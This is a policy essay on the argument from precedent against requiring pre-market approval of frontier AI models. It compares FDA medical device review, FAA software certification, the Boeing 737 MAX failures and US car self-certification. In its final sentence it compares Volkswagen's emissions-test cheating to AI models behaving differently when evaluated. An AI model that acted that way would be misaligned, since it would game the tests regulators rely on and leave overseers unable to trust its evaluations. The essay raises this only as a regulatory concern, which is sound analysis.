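# Pre-market approval of general-purpose software: the argument from precedent and frontier AI models

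## What is the argument from precedent, and what would count as a precedent?

Under pre-market approval, a company cannot sell or release a product until a public authority has examined it and given permission. In the United States, a drug company cannot sell a new medicine until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it, and airlines cannot fly passengers in a new type of airliner until the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies the design. Since 2023, some legislators, researchers and AI executives have proposed similar rules for frontier models, the general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability available at the time.

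Opponents of pre-market approval argue partly from history. Regulators approve software only when it is part of a product with a defined and dangerous job, such as an insulin pump or an airliner's flight controls. They have never required approval for general-purpose software, meaning software whose maker does not fix the task people will use it for, such as an operating system, a spreadsheet or a browser. If a frontier model is more like a spreadsheet than an insulin pump, requiring approval would break sharply with how governments have treated computing.

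### The proposals

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, publicized the idea in May 2023, when he told a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license AI work above a certain level of capability. That September, Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, published a legislative framework that included a licensing regime under an independent oversight body, covering models like GPT-4. In a paper the same year, Markus Anderljung and colleagues proposed requiring a government licence to deploy a frontier model widely, and possibly to develop one at all. They noted that such permissions are common in air travel, power generation, drug manufacturing and banking. Cole Salvador later drafted a more detailed approval scheme.

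Hawley and Blumenthal returned in September 2025 with the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. According to the libertarian magazine Reason (2025), which is critical of the idea, Hawley wants to make developers submit their models to the Energy Department before they get permission to deploy them commercially.

On 6 May 2026, Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, said the administration was studying "possibly an executive order" under which future models would be released only once "proven safe, just like an FDA drug". Bloomberg Law's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026) reported his words the same day. He was speaking only of models that might create security vulnerabilities, not of all frontier models. His remarks were prompted by Mythos, a model from the AI company Anthropic. Federal News Network's *WH 'studying'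 AI security executive order* reported that Mythos could quickly find and exploit decades-old flaws in widely used software, and that Anthropic had let only a handful of partner companies use it.

Hassett's idea met resistance from the technology industry and other parts of the White House, according to *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, from the think tank CSIS. Executive Order 14409, which followed in June, disclaimed mandatory licensing, as Just Security notes. Around the same time, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for binding regulation like that for cars, airplanes and drugs, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Of course the government should regulate AI* (2026).

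Anderljung, Hassett and Amodei all drew their precedents from drugs, aircraft, cars, power stations or banks. None cited an operating system that once needed a licence, which is weak evidence that the opponents are roughly right about the history.

### The argument in steps

Set out in full, the argument runs as follows:

1. Regulators have approved software only as part of a defined safety-critical product, such as a medical device or an aircraft.
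2. No regulator has ever required approval of general-purpose software before its release.
3. Frontier models are general-purpose software.
4. To require approval of frontier models would therefore break with settled practice.
5. So governments should not require it, or at least should not do so without a special justification.

The claim that regulators have never approved general-purpose software before its release can be checked against the record, and one good counterexample would refute it. Whether a frontier model counts as general-purpose software is a question of classification. The conclusion is a judgement about what governments ought to do, which does not follow from the record alone.

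This is a reconstruction of the argument. People who make it usually state two or three of the steps and leave the rest implicit, and they tend to omit the opening concession about medical devices and aircraft.

### Who argues it, and in what words

The best-known slogan comes from Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a venture capital firm that invests in AI start-ups. In *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*, published on the firm's website, Perault (2025) wrote that governments have long regulated technology "based on how it's used, not how it's made". He points out that no single law governs how engineers build computers, but a person who commits a crime with a computer is held responsible for it. Similarly, lawmakers do not dictate how to make hammers. In 1992, Congress helped the internet develop without placing any burden on TCP/IP, the protocol that computers use to exchange data over networks,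 or on the protocols behind websites and email.

Taken literally, Perault's general statement is wrong, because aircraft and drugs are technologies and regulators look very closely at how companies make both. His essay mentions neither. The claim is defensible only if it is limited to general-purpose computing, with an explicit exception for software inside dangerous products. The reconstruction opens with that exception because it makes the argument much stronger.

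In December 2024 Martin Casado, a general partner at the same firm, called a proposed rule for AI "a paradigmatic shift that is divergent from 30 to 40 years of policy", as Brice (2024) reported in *A16z's Martin Casado says he doesn't want to drive the AI regulation conversation anymore*. He was talking about developer liability, not licensing, in SB 1047, a California bill on safety testing and risk mitigation for large models, which the governor had vetoed. He also said that "maybe" such a shift was worth making for AI, and that as a venture capitalist he had a bias. Opponents of licensing can fairly make the same argument, since a duty to ask permission departs further from past software policy than a duty to pay for harm, but they should not present it as Casado's view of licensing.

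Casado and Perault returned to the theme in a16z's podcast *How Should AI Be Regulated?*, this time including encryption among their examples of how governments have handled software. Encryption fits their argument awkwardly, because the US government required licences for it for years, at least for export.

Adam Thierer, a senior fellow at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, has made the historical case at greater length than anyone at a16z. In his testimony for the House hearing *White House Overreach on AI*, Thierer (2024) asked Congress to build on the policy of the 1990s, when, he said, Congress and the Clinton administration let digital technologies be "born free". He argued that AI services should not now be "guilty until proven innocent". In a set of principles attached to the testimony, he added that America has no "Federal Computer Commission". R Street Institute's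 *We absolutely do not need an FDA for AI* repeats a variant of this point, that the digital revolution needed no "Federal Internet Agency or National Software Bureau".

The lack of a software agency proves less than Thierer's phrasing suggests, because a government can approve software without one. The FDA, for example, approves some software in medical devices under powers that have nothing to do with computing as such. Thierer would probably not object to this point, since he wants existing agencies to oversee AI sector by sector. A search for precedents therefore has to look at what authorities did, whatever they were called.

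Thierer has also attacked licensing explicitly. In June 2023 (the Federalist Society's date), he and Neil Chilson wrote R Street Institute's *The Problem with AI Licensing & an "FDA for Algorithms"* against proposals for a pre-market approval regime for AI. After Hassett's remark, *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* (2026) applied the historical argument directly to approval, which it called "a major about-face on how America has approached software". The essay contains nearly the whole argument. It also contrasts pills, which companies design and test for a specific use, with models, which are "general purpose tools".

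Castro (2026), in *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety*, classifies models a little differently, as "more analogous to software, publishing, or speech" than to drugs. Comparing models to publishing or speech lets opponents of pre-approval argue that the Constitution forbids it. If that holds, it is a much stronger objection than that American regulators never required approval for software. It may hold only in part. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) concludes that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights, the learned numbers that determine how the model behaves. Opponents need to defend the constitutional objection separately, because the absence of past approval requirements for software does not show that such requirements would be unconstitutional.

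### From "never" to "should not"

Even if no government has ever required pre-market approval for general-purpose software, it does not follow that none should. New kinds of regulation lack a precedent by definition. The Los Angeles Times column observes that regulation of technology almost always follows the harm, and cites the case of finance, where the Securities and Exchange Commission was created in 1934, five years after the crash. On that view, the absence of licensing so far is roughly what one would expect whether or not licensing is now a good idea.

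Finding a precedent would not settle the question either. If somebody found a country that had once licensed operating systems, opponents could reply that the country had made a mistake. They would also keep their other objections. Castro's essay alone has several that don't depend on a lack of precedent. It argues that the FAA takes five to nine years to review an aircraft's safety, while developers often measure a model's development cycle in months, that approval would tempt politicians to interfere, and that foreign developers would carry on regardless.

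Even Thierer accepts that strong enough facts can overturn the presumption. His general position is "permissionless innovation", the view that innovators should not need prior approval. But in the R Street Institute interview *Bottling Up Innovation, Adam Thierer's Fight for Technological Freedom*, he allows for precaution where a harm is "highly probable, tangible, immediate, irreversible, and catastrophic". These conditions are demanding, and a supporter of licensing might say that a large enough catastrophe justifies precaution well before anyone can show that it is highly probable. That disagreement probably matters more than any about the history of spreadsheets. Because Thierer allows exceptions, the weaker form of the conclusion, in which approval needs a special justification, is the one worth testing.

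The same history can also be used to argue for licensing. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* lists FAA certification, the FDA's staged approval and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's accident-prevention requirements as "tested frameworks" for licensing AI models, whereas Thierer sees a boundary that regulators have respected. Which reading is better depends on why regulators did not require approval for spreadsheets. If the reason was that spreadsheets are general-purpose, the boundary also covers frontier models, but it may not if the reason was that spreadsheets rarely cause deaths.

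### Five conditions for a precedent

"Approval" is a loose word, and both sides gain from the looseness. Supporters of licensing can count almost any government check as a precedent, and opponents can dismiss almost any check as something else. A full precedent for the approval of frontier models would have to meet five conditions:

1. A public authority makes the decision.
2. It decides before release.
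3. It has the power to refuse.
4. It decides on general-purpose software itself, not on a larger product that contains the software.
5. Its decision governs the home market.

Many familiar rules meet only some of these. The table includes two forms of conformity assessment, in which the maker or an outside body checks before sale that a product meets set requirements.

| Rule | How it works | Everyday example | Why it is not pre-market approval |
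|---|---|---|---|
| Self-certification | The maker declares that its product meets the rules, and the authority acts only afterwards | A toy maker in the EU builds a teddy bear to the published standards and applies the CE mark itself | No authority decides before sale |
| Outside conformity assessment | An independent body checks the product before sale | A testing company examines a new model of gas boiler for the EU market | The body that decides is usually private |
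| Notification | The maker tells the authority what it will sell and waits for no answer | A cosmetics firm enters a new face cream in an EU database | The authority has no power to refuse |
| Licensing of persons | The authority approves a person or a firm | A driving licence | The decision concerns the driver, not the car |
| Export licence | The government permits a firm to send a good, software or technology abroad, or to give foreign nationals access to it | A US shop sells night-vision goggles to a local hunter but generally needs a licence to post them overseas | The home market stays open |
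| Procurement rule | A government sets terms for what it buys | A city buys only low-emission buses | The maker can still sell to everyone else |
| Recall | The authority or the maker withdraws a product already on sale | A supermarket clears contaminated lettuce from its shelves | It comes after release |

Similar distinctions matter for AI. Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, treat disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing as separate options, but headlines blur them. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports on a Senate draft with a power to block. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports* describes an October 2026 Anthropic proposal under which the Commerce Department could ask a federal judge to halt a model that poses an imminent risk of mass casualties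 or of more than $1 billion in damage. Even if a judge used this power before launch, it would differ from an approval requirement, because a developer that had heard nothing from the authority could release its model instead of having to wait.

The Harvard political scientist Carpenter (2024) uses a stricter term, "approval regulation", for a licence that depends at least partly on a minimum of experiment, as a drug licence depends on clinical trials. The five conditions do not require experiments, so an authority that decides after only reading the paperwork could still meet them. Nor do they require a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. The operator of a North Sea oil platform, for example, has to write one. A regulator might ask an applicant for a safety case, but the safety case is not itself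 a form of permission.

The requirement that the authority judge general-purpose software itself will cause the most trouble. Carpenter says approval might fit frontier AI badly partly because the regulated product is difficult to define. The usual definitions do not help much. One quoted by the Center for American Progress describes frontier models as "highly capable general-purpose AI models", which makes their classification as general-purpose software look settled before anyone has argued for it. But a model can be general-purpose and still differ from a spreadsheet in the respect that matters to a regulator.

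The five conditions together make a strict test, which favours the opponents because "never" is easier to defend when a precedent has to match on more points. The following sections therefore score each historical case on all five conditions instead of giving a yes or no. A rule that met four conditions and failed only because it applied to exports would not refute "never" in the strict sense, but it would show that a government had once examined general-purpose software and claimed the right to refuse permission.

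## How is software in medical devices approved, and why is general-purpose software left out?

Medical devices are the clearest example of a government approving software before sale. The FDA has authorized about 1,450 devices that use AI since the first in 1995, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). The software may run inside hardware such as a scanner, or it may be the whole product. An app that analyses heart traces can be a medical device even though the ordinary smartphone it runs on is not. Whether and how device law applies to a product depends on its intended use, which is the purpose its maker claims for it.

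### From a claim to a clearance

A company that wants to sell health software in the United States must first work out whether the software is a medical device. Section 201(h) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, reprinted in Innolitics' *Is my software a medical device?* (2026), defines a device as an instrument, machine or similar article intended to diagnose, cure, mitigate, treat or prevent disease, or to affect the structure or function of the body. The definition contains nothing about algorithms or computing power. Innolitics, a consultancy that prepares FDA submissions, tells its clients to choose their claims first and then work out the legal consequences.

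The FDA's *Policy for Device Software Functions and Mobile Medical Applications* (2022) gives the example of an app that switches on a small light. The app is not a device if its maker offers it for general lighting, but if the maker promotes it to doctors as a light for examining patients, its intended use resembles that of an ophthalmoscope, which is a device. The agency judges the maker's intent from labels, advertisements, spoken and written statements by the maker's representatives, and the circumstances in which the maker distributes the product.

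The FDA then sorts devices by risk into Class I (low), Class II (moderate) and Class III (high). All makers have general duties, such as reporting adverse events, but a device's class largely determines what the FDA examines before sale. Many simple devices need no premarket review, and the rest have three main routes to market.

Most moderate-risk devices take the 510(k) route, formally called premarket notification. The maker picks a device that is already legally on the market and shows that its own is "substantially equivalent" in intended use, technological characteristics and performance. Despite the name, the maker has to wait for the FDA's decision. The FDA "clears" the device if it agrees that the two are equivalent, and can refuse if it doesn't.

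If a new kind of device has low or moderate risk and no suitable predecessor, its maker can file a De Novo request, asking the FDA to classify the device on its own merits. Class III devices need full premarket approval, which requires the maker to produce clinical evidence.

According to the Congressional Research Service, the FDA cleared most of those 1,450 AI devices through 510(k). Full approval is therefore rare even among medical AI products, and Hassett's comparison with drugs implies a much stricter standard than the FDA applies to most medical AI. The 510(k) route would also be awkward to copy for frontier AI, because it relies on comparing a new product with an accepted predecessor, and the AI models that worry people most can do things their predecessors could not.

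### What device law leaves out

The FDA's 2022 policy gives the example of an imaginary phone called BrandNamePhone. People can run medical apps on it, but its maker does not market it for medical use, so the phone is not a medical device and its maker is not a device manufacturer. Companies that only run app stores, supply internet connections or provide general-purpose computing are not device manufacturers either. The FDA's *Device Software Functions Including Mobile Medical Applications* confirms that the policy does not regulate the sale or general consumer use of smartphones and tablets.

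American regulators left general-purpose software out partly by choice. The statutory definition of a device includes components, and the FDA treats a phone as a component when a medical app runs on it, but it exempts the phone's maker from registration and the quality-system rules. When general-purpose computing moved into medicine, the FDA regulated the medical function rather than the platform, and opponents of licensing can fairly cite that as evidence of settled practice.

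The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 is weaker evidence for them, although it is the law that most visibly removed software from the FDA's reach. Congress took five kinds of software function out of the device definition:

- administrative support for health facilities, such as billing and scheduling;
- encouragement of a healthy lifestyle, if unrelated to any disease;
- electronic patient records;
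- transfer, storage and display of test results and device data;
- some decision support for health professionals, if they can review the basis for a recommendation themselves.

All five are health software. Spreadsheets and operating systems needed no exclusion, because their makers had never claimed a medical purpose. Congress decided in the Act that some health software was not worth regulating as a device, but it did not decide that general-purpose software should be free of approval.

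The exclusions apply to individual functions, so one product can contain both regulated and unregulated parts. The FDA can bring a patient-records, data-transfer or decision-support function back under device law if it finds that the function is reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences. It cannot do this for functions covered by the administrative and lifestyle exclusions. The agency also chooses not to enforce the rules against some low-risk software that meets the definition of a device.

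European law is more explicit about general-purpose software. Recital 19 of the EU Medical Device Regulation states that such software is not a medical device, even when people use it in a healthcare setting, and neither is software for lifestyle and well-being. A recital explains what a law means but does not itself impose duties.

The FDA's job here is to regulate medical products, and the rule that excludes spreadsheets mostly reflects the limits of that job. The rule is therefore weak evidence about whether another authority should examine powerful software, such as frontier models, for other dangers.

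### An operating system inside a device

Device makers use a lot of software they did not write. Giese's *Off the Shelf Software Best Practices FAQs and Examples* lists Windows, Linux, web browsers, the Python programming language and Amazon's cloud storage as common examples. The FDA's *Off-The-Shelf Software Use in Medical Devices* (2023) defines such a component as "off-the-shelf" if it is generally available and the device maker cannot claim complete control over its life cycle. The device maker "still bears the responsibility" for the safety and performance of the finished product.

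If a company builds a hospital heart monitor on Windows, the FDA recommends that the company's application identify the exact version and patch, explain why Windows suits this device, and describe its expected limitations. The company should assess the risks of using Windows and supply test results. It should also explain what stops hospital staff from running a word processor or a game on the monitor. Ideally, the monitor checks its software every time it starts, and if it finds the wrong version, it warns the operator and shuts down safely.

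If a software failure could probably kill or seriously injure someone, the FDA also requires the monitor's manufacturer to give some assurance that Microsoft's development methods are adequate and that someone will keep maintaining the software. Microsoft itself does not apply for approval, and it can keep selling Windows to everyone else while the FDA reviews the monitor.

IEC 62304, the international standard for medical device software, uses the term "software of unknown provenance" for generally available components that were not developed for medical devices, and for older software without adequate development records. Here too, the device maker has to specify what it needs from the software and deal with the risks.

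Device review thus fails only one condition for a precedent, which is that the authority must decide on the general-purpose software itself. FDA reviewers may read a good deal about Windows, and a weakness in Windows could lead them to reject an application, but the rejection would keep only the heart monitor off the market.

### One language model, sold four ways

A language model does not fit neatly into this arrangement, because it can discuss chest pain with a patient even if no device maker has built a product around it. The FDA's *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024), a briefing for an advisory committee, applied the usual reasoning to foundation models, the general-purpose models that developers adapt for many tasks. Their makers typically do not create them for an individual product or intend them as medical devices. The same foundation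 model could support a tool that finds tumour tissue in a biopsy image and a chatbot that discusses the pathology report.

Take a single model, with identical code and weights, and change only how a company sells it:

| Sold as | What the seller claims | Position under US device law | FDA review before launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| General assistant | It answers questions on any subject | Not a device, because the seller claims no medical purpose | None |
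| Wellness tool | It helps people sleep and eat better | Not a device, if the function is unrelated to disease | None |
| Reference aid for doctors | It suggests diagnoses and shows its reasons | Not a device, if doctors can check the reasons and it analyses no medical images or signals | None |
| Diagnostic tool | It tells patients what is causing their symptoms, or interprets X-rays | A device | Usually 510(k) or De Novo |

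OpenAI's ChatGPT Health is the best-known product near the line between wellness and medicine. The consultancy Innolitics thinks OpenAI has kept it on the wellness side, and so avoided an FDA submission, by carefully limiting its claims about the product. It suspects that the political climate has also helped. This is its interpretation, not an FDA ruling, but it fits the statute, under which the same capability can be a device or not depending on what the seller says it is for.

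As of June 2026, the Congressional Research Service found no sign that the FDA had authorized any device based on generative AI. MedTech Dive reported in September that no device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way. Some are in development. The FDA has given a patient-facing application from RecovryAI "breakthrough" status, which offers help with development and review but is not permission to sell. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* lists two more products with this status, tools from Cognita and Aidoc that draft chest X-ray reports for radiologists.

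The odd result is that general assistants can already answer medical questions without device review, while companies that openly claim a medical purpose for generative AI have yet to get a product through that review.

### The FDA's paper of August 2026

On 18 August 2026 the FDA asked for public comment on how to handle these products, in *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. The paper is not guidance, even in draft, and the agency explicitly left open whether its ideas would need new legal powers. It applies only to software that already counts as a device.

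The FDA starts with a way to rate risk by how independently the software acts and how badly a wrong output could hurt someone. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) lists four levels of independence: giving information, directing an action, taking an action under a clinician's supervision, and acting fully autonomously. In an example from Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), a program that estimates the chance of heart disease some years from now rates lower on independence than one that sends a patient to the emergency room. A chatbot may change levels during a conversation, beginning with general information and ending with instructions.

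Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) points out that the FDA has not explained how the scheme's two axes relate to Classes I to III, or when a generative function counts as a device. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, supported the two axes in its *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), but asked the FDA to exclude tools that fall outside the statutory definition of a device.

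Generative AI is harder to test than ordinary medical software, for which reviewers can try a representative sample of inputs and check the outputs. With generative AI, the FDA wrote, the range of both "may be too large for such testing to be practical" (quoted in Eglovitch, 2026, *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*). The agency is considering an approach closer to how doctors are assessed, which doesn't involve testing them on every possible patient. A maker would first test the device on benchmarks of clinical knowledge and safe behaviour, then confirm the results in realistic conditions, for instance by running it alongside a hospital's normal work without affecting anyone's care.

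Lenz thinks the FDA has skipped the more basic question of how to write design requirements for a product whose outputs vary and which may keep changing. A test needs a pass mark, which normally comes from those requirements.

Even in its most ambitious thinking about general-purpose models, the FDA would evaluate the finished product as people will use it, and would not judge or approve the underlying model on its own. This keeps the evaluation manageable, since a maker of X-ray software can at least name the patients, users and findings that matter.

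### When someone else changes the model

The FDA reviews a device at one point in time and has traditionally expected it to change little afterward. Significant changes usually require another submission. This approach works better for a hip implant than for software that its maker plans to retrain.

The FDA's answer is the predetermined change control plan, in which a maker describes planned modifications and how it will assess them. For example, a company that sells software for detecting irregular heartbeats might intend to retrain it on new recordings. Its plan could specify which parts may change, what tests each new version must pass and how the company will tell users. Once the FDA has accepted the plan along with the device, the company can make those changes without a new submission, provided that it follows the plan and the device remains safe and effective. The FDA suggested the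 idea in 2019 and, according to Covington, the first plans appeared as early as 2020. Congress authorized them in 2022, and the FDA published final guidance on plans for AI devices in August 2025.

Generative AI complicates this because another company may make the change. Suppose the heartbeat company adds a chatbot built on a frontier developer's model. The developer might update the model for reasons unrelated to the device. The heartbeat company could hardly describe such an update in advance, and might learn little about what changed. In the August paper, the FDA asks how device makers should detect and evaluate these updates. Possibilities include technical controls over versions and contracts that require notice.

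The agency also raises the idea of a voluntary master file, in which a model developer would give it confidential information about training data, known failures, safeguards and commitments on updates. Device makers could refer to the file in their own applications without seeing its contents. According to Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), the file would not clear the model for any medical use, and the device maker would still have to show that its own product was safe and effective. The off-the-shelf rule gives the same responsibility to device makers that use software from companies such as Microsoft, but with a master file the FDA would also get information directly from developers that chose to take part.

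The FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Lenz is doubtful, writing that the device center has suggested this trade before but, in her experience, has been reluctant to make it. Lawyers also disagree about how much of the FDA paper's approach current law allows. Mondaq's *FDA’s Generative AI Discussion Paper Signals A Break From The Past* says the overall approach would almost certainly need new legislation, while Lenz thinks the premarket ideas appear to fit existing processes and only the later monitoring may need new powers.

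### When users ignore the claims

One objection to regulating by intended use is that a wrong answer about chest pain is just as dangerous from a general assistant as from a regulated diagnostic app, and people do not check the seller's claims before they ask. The FDA's *Generative Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Digital Mental Health Medical Devices* (2025) acknowledges that users confuse wellness apps with medical devices. By then, there were tens of thousands of apps for monitoring or supporting mental health, and the FDA had reviewed few of them. It had authorized more than 1,200 AI devices, but none for mental health.

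Regulating software by its maker's claims can discourage safety features. Innolitics describes a mental health platform that wanted to scan users' messages for signs of self-harm. Detecting that risk is arguably a diagnosis, so the feature could have turned an unregulated app into a regulated medical device. Another country's regulator had already taken that view, and the company had withdrawn the feature there.

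Defenders of the intended-use test can reply that the FDA does not have to accept a seller's stated purpose. The legal test is objective intent, and evidence that a firm knowingly offers a product for an unadvertised purpose can count against the firm. A small-print disclaimer will not protect a company whose sales staff promise diagnoses. The agency also noted in the August paper that an instruction may still be an instruction after "talk to your doctor" is added, though that remark concerns how to rate products that are already devices.

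This reply works against sellers who misstate what their product is for, but much less well against a company that sincerely offers a general assistant and finds its customers using it as a doctor. Under the FDA's policy on phones, a platform does not become a medical device merely because people can use it for medicine, which suggests the agency should not regulate such an assistant as one.

A better defence of relying on intended use is that reviewers can't decide whether a device is safe and effective without knowing which patients it is for, who will operate it and what it is supposed to detect. The FDA warned in 2024 that it may struggle even to classify a generative device if the intended use is poorly defined. I don't think this answers the chest pain problem, but it does explain why extending device law to every chatbot would be difficult.

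To cover that problem, a regulator would need another way to choose which products to examine. Most proposals for licensing frontier models choose by the model's capability, which device law has never used as its test.

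## How is software in aircraft and cars approved?

Device law depends heavily on what a maker claims for its software. Aviation regulators instead ask what would happen to the aircraft if the software failed, but they still approve a product. The FAA issues a type certificate for the design of an aircraft, engine or propeller, and accepts the software as part of that design rather than issuing it a separate type certificate.

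A manufacturer such as Boeing starts by applying for a certificate. The FAA and the company agree on which airworthiness rules apply to the design (the "certification basis") and how the company will show it meets each one. The company then carries out analyses, ground tests and flight tests. FAA staff check some of the results, and company employees authorized to act for the FAA check much of the rest.

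*Certified Safe* (Cole Salvador, 2024) borrows this sequence for frontier AI. The regulator and the developer would write a certification basis while the model was in training, and the developer would later run experiments to show that the model met each requirement. Salvador considers writing a specific and comprehensive list of requirements one of the scheme's main difficulties. Aircraft makers, by contrast, have decades of airworthiness rules to start from and a fairly settled method for working out what the software has to do.

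### From a hazard to a software level

For airliners, the method runs roughly as follows:

1. Engineers list the aircraft's functions and ask how each could fail. The elevators, which pitch the nose up or down, might move without a command from the pilot.
2. They rate each failure by its effect on the aircraft and the people in it.
3. The rating determines how rare the failure has to be, which may force the designers to add a second sensor or a backup computer.
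4. Any software that could cause or contribute to the failure receives a level from A to E, according to the severity.
5. The level determines how many objectives the software's developers must meet under DO-178C, the industry standard for airborne software. The FAA accepts DO-178C as one way, though not the only way, to comply with its rules.

| Level | Severity rating | Typical effect of the failure | Highest acceptable frequency per flight hour | DO-178C objectives |
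|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | The aircraft cannot continue to fly and land safely | About 1 in a billion | 71 |
| B | Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few occupants | About 1 in 10 million | 69 |
| C | Major | Discomfort, possibly injuries | About 1 in 100,000 | 62 |
| D | Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | Can be more frequent | 26 |
| E | No safety effect | None | No limit | 0 |

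The numbers of objectives come from Rapita Systems, which sells testing tools to avionics developers. Some older documents list 66 for Level A, the figure from the previous edition, DO-178B.

The one-in-a-billion figure comes from FAA guidance, not DO-178C. FAA regulations require a catastrophic failure to be "extremely improbable", which the guidance interprets as a probability of about one in a billion per flight hour. The figure applies to a failure of the whole system, such as the loss of all flight controls. A single aircraft would have to fly continuously for about 114,000 years to reach a billion hours. Nobody claims to have measured the failure rate of the software itself that precisely, because no test could run for long enough. DO-178C relies on disciplined development instead.

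An objective is something the developers have to show, such as that the source code matches the requirements or that the tests exercise enough of the code. The tests become more demanding as the level rises. At Level C, they must run every statement in the program. At Level B, they must also produce every outcome of every decision, and at Level A they must show that each condition within a decision can change the outcome by itself. For example, an aircraft's thrust reversers might be meant to open only if the wheels are on the ground and the pilot has pulled a lever. Level A tests have to show that the reversers stay closed if either condition is unmet, even when the other is met.

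At its higher levels, DO-178C also requires developers to trace code back to requirements and remove code that serves none. If the program contains features that the aircraft does not use, developers must show that those features can't switch on by accident. No developer can currently do this for a frontier model, because nobody wrote its abilities down as requirements, and developers discover some of them only after training.

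### One operating system in two places

An aircraft manufacturer might buy a real-time operating system from another company and install identical copies in two places. Such a system divides a computer's processor time so that urgent tasks finish on schedule.

One copy of the operating system runs on the flight control computer, which reads the pilot's controls and moves the elevators many times a second. If the operating system delayed a command to the elevators at the wrong moment, the aircraft could crash. The manufacturer therefore needs Level A evidence for this copy, which must cover all 71 objectives and include tests on the actual computer.

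The other copy runs the seat-back entertainment. If it freezes, passengers can't watch their films but safety isn't affected, so the software is Level E, for which DO-178C sets no objectives. The manufacturer still has to show that the entertainment system cannot disturb the flight controls, usually by keeping the two systems separate. If the same screens also carry the crew's safety announcements, a freeze has some effect on safety and the level may rise.

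The FAA cannot decide how much evidence the operating system needs until it knows which computer will run it. This supports the opponents of licensing, who say that regulators approve software only for a specific use. But the seat-back copy escapes scrutiny only because it has no way to affect the flight controls. A frontier model with internet access may have many ways to affect important systems, whatever product its developer sells it in.

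Aircraft certification, like device review, meets four of the five conditions for a precedent. It fails the remaining one because the authority judges the aircraft, not the general-purpose software in it.

### How the Boeing 737 MAX passed

The method depends on the hazard analysis. If engineers misjudge what a failure would do, every later step is based on that mistake, including the choice of software level. Boeing made such a mistake with the 737 MAX, which the FAA certified in March 2017.

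The Boeing 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, and they tended to push the nose up in some steep manoeuvres. Boeing wanted the new aircraft to handle like the old ones so that pilots would need little retraining. It therefore added a software function called MCAS, which could push the nose down by moving the horizontal stabilizer on the tail. MCAS used only one sensor to measure the aircraft's angle to the oncoming air, although the aircraft had two.

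Boeing rated an unintended activation of MCAS in normal flight as a "major" failure, two steps below catastrophic. It assumed that pilots would notice the unwanted stabilizer movement and correct it within a few seconds. The US National Transportation Safety Board examined that assumption in September 2019 and found that Boeing had tested pilots in a simulator by moving the stabilizer, but had not simulated the broken sensor that might cause the movement. The pilots therefore didn't face the several other cockpit warnings that a broken sensor would set off at the same time.

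In October 2018 a faulty sensor reading repeatedly triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta, and the crash killed 189 people. In March 2019 much the same happened on an Ethiopian Airlines flight from Addis Ababa, killing 157.

MCAS did what its specification called for when it received a false reading. A more rigorous check of the code against the requirements would probably not have prevented either crash, because the requirements were wrong. DO-178C would have required more evidence at a higher software level, but more importantly, a higher rating would have made the design's reliance on one sensor very hard to defend.

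Opponents of licensing can say that the FAA's prestigious approval falsely reassured airlines and passengers around the world. They can also point out that the FAA had a far easier task than an AI regulator would have, because it was examining a familiar type of aircraft with a known purpose. Supporters can reply that the FAA never properly tested Boeing's assumption. The agency had delegated much of the work to Boeing employees, and investigators for a US House committee later found that Boeing had withheld important information about MCAS.

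The supporters explain this failure better. Congress evidently agreed, since in December 2020 it tightened disclosure and oversight instead of abandoning certification. But the case suggests that approval is only as good as the regulator's ability to question the developer's account of what could go wrong, and an AI developer would know much more about its model than any regulator.

It also complicates the safety record that licensing advocates cite. *Certified Safe* calls the FAA's process "remarkably successful" and notes that American commercial aviation had only two fatalities between 2010 and the paper's writing in 2024. Both MAX crashes involved foreign airlines, so that count excludes the 346 people who died in them, even though the FAA had certified the aircraft type. The count also predates the January 2025 collision between an airliner and an army helicopter near Washington, which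 killed 67.

### American car makers certify themselves

Amodei uses cars as one of his models for AI regulation. Cars sold in the United States must meet binding safety rules, but the government doesn't approve cars for safety before they are sold. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) writes standards for things like brakes and airbags. In a letter about seat covers, NHTSA wrote that it "does not approve or certify vehicles or items of equipment". Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles comply, and the agency periodically tests some of them.

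NHTSA (2020) confirmed that its test procedures govern only its own compliance checks, so a manufacturer does not have to design a car that the agency can test. If a procedure required turning a steering wheel, a manufacturer could still certify a car without one, as long as the car met the standard.

When a vehicle turns out to be unsafe, the main remedy is a recall. In December 2023, after an investigation by NHTSA, Tesla recalled about two million cars in the United States to change their Autopilot driver-assistance software. Owners received most of the fixes over the air. Tesla had not needed federal safety approval to put Autopilot on the road, and customers had been using versions of it for about eight years.

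The American system has two exceptions. The first is that a company cannot sell a new car model until the Environmental Protection Agency certifies its emissions. Volkswagen obtained such certificates for hundreds of thousands of diesel cars whose software detected an emissions test and reduced pollution only during the test. The agency exposed the deception in September 2015. AI regulators would have a similar worry about models that behave differently under evaluation.

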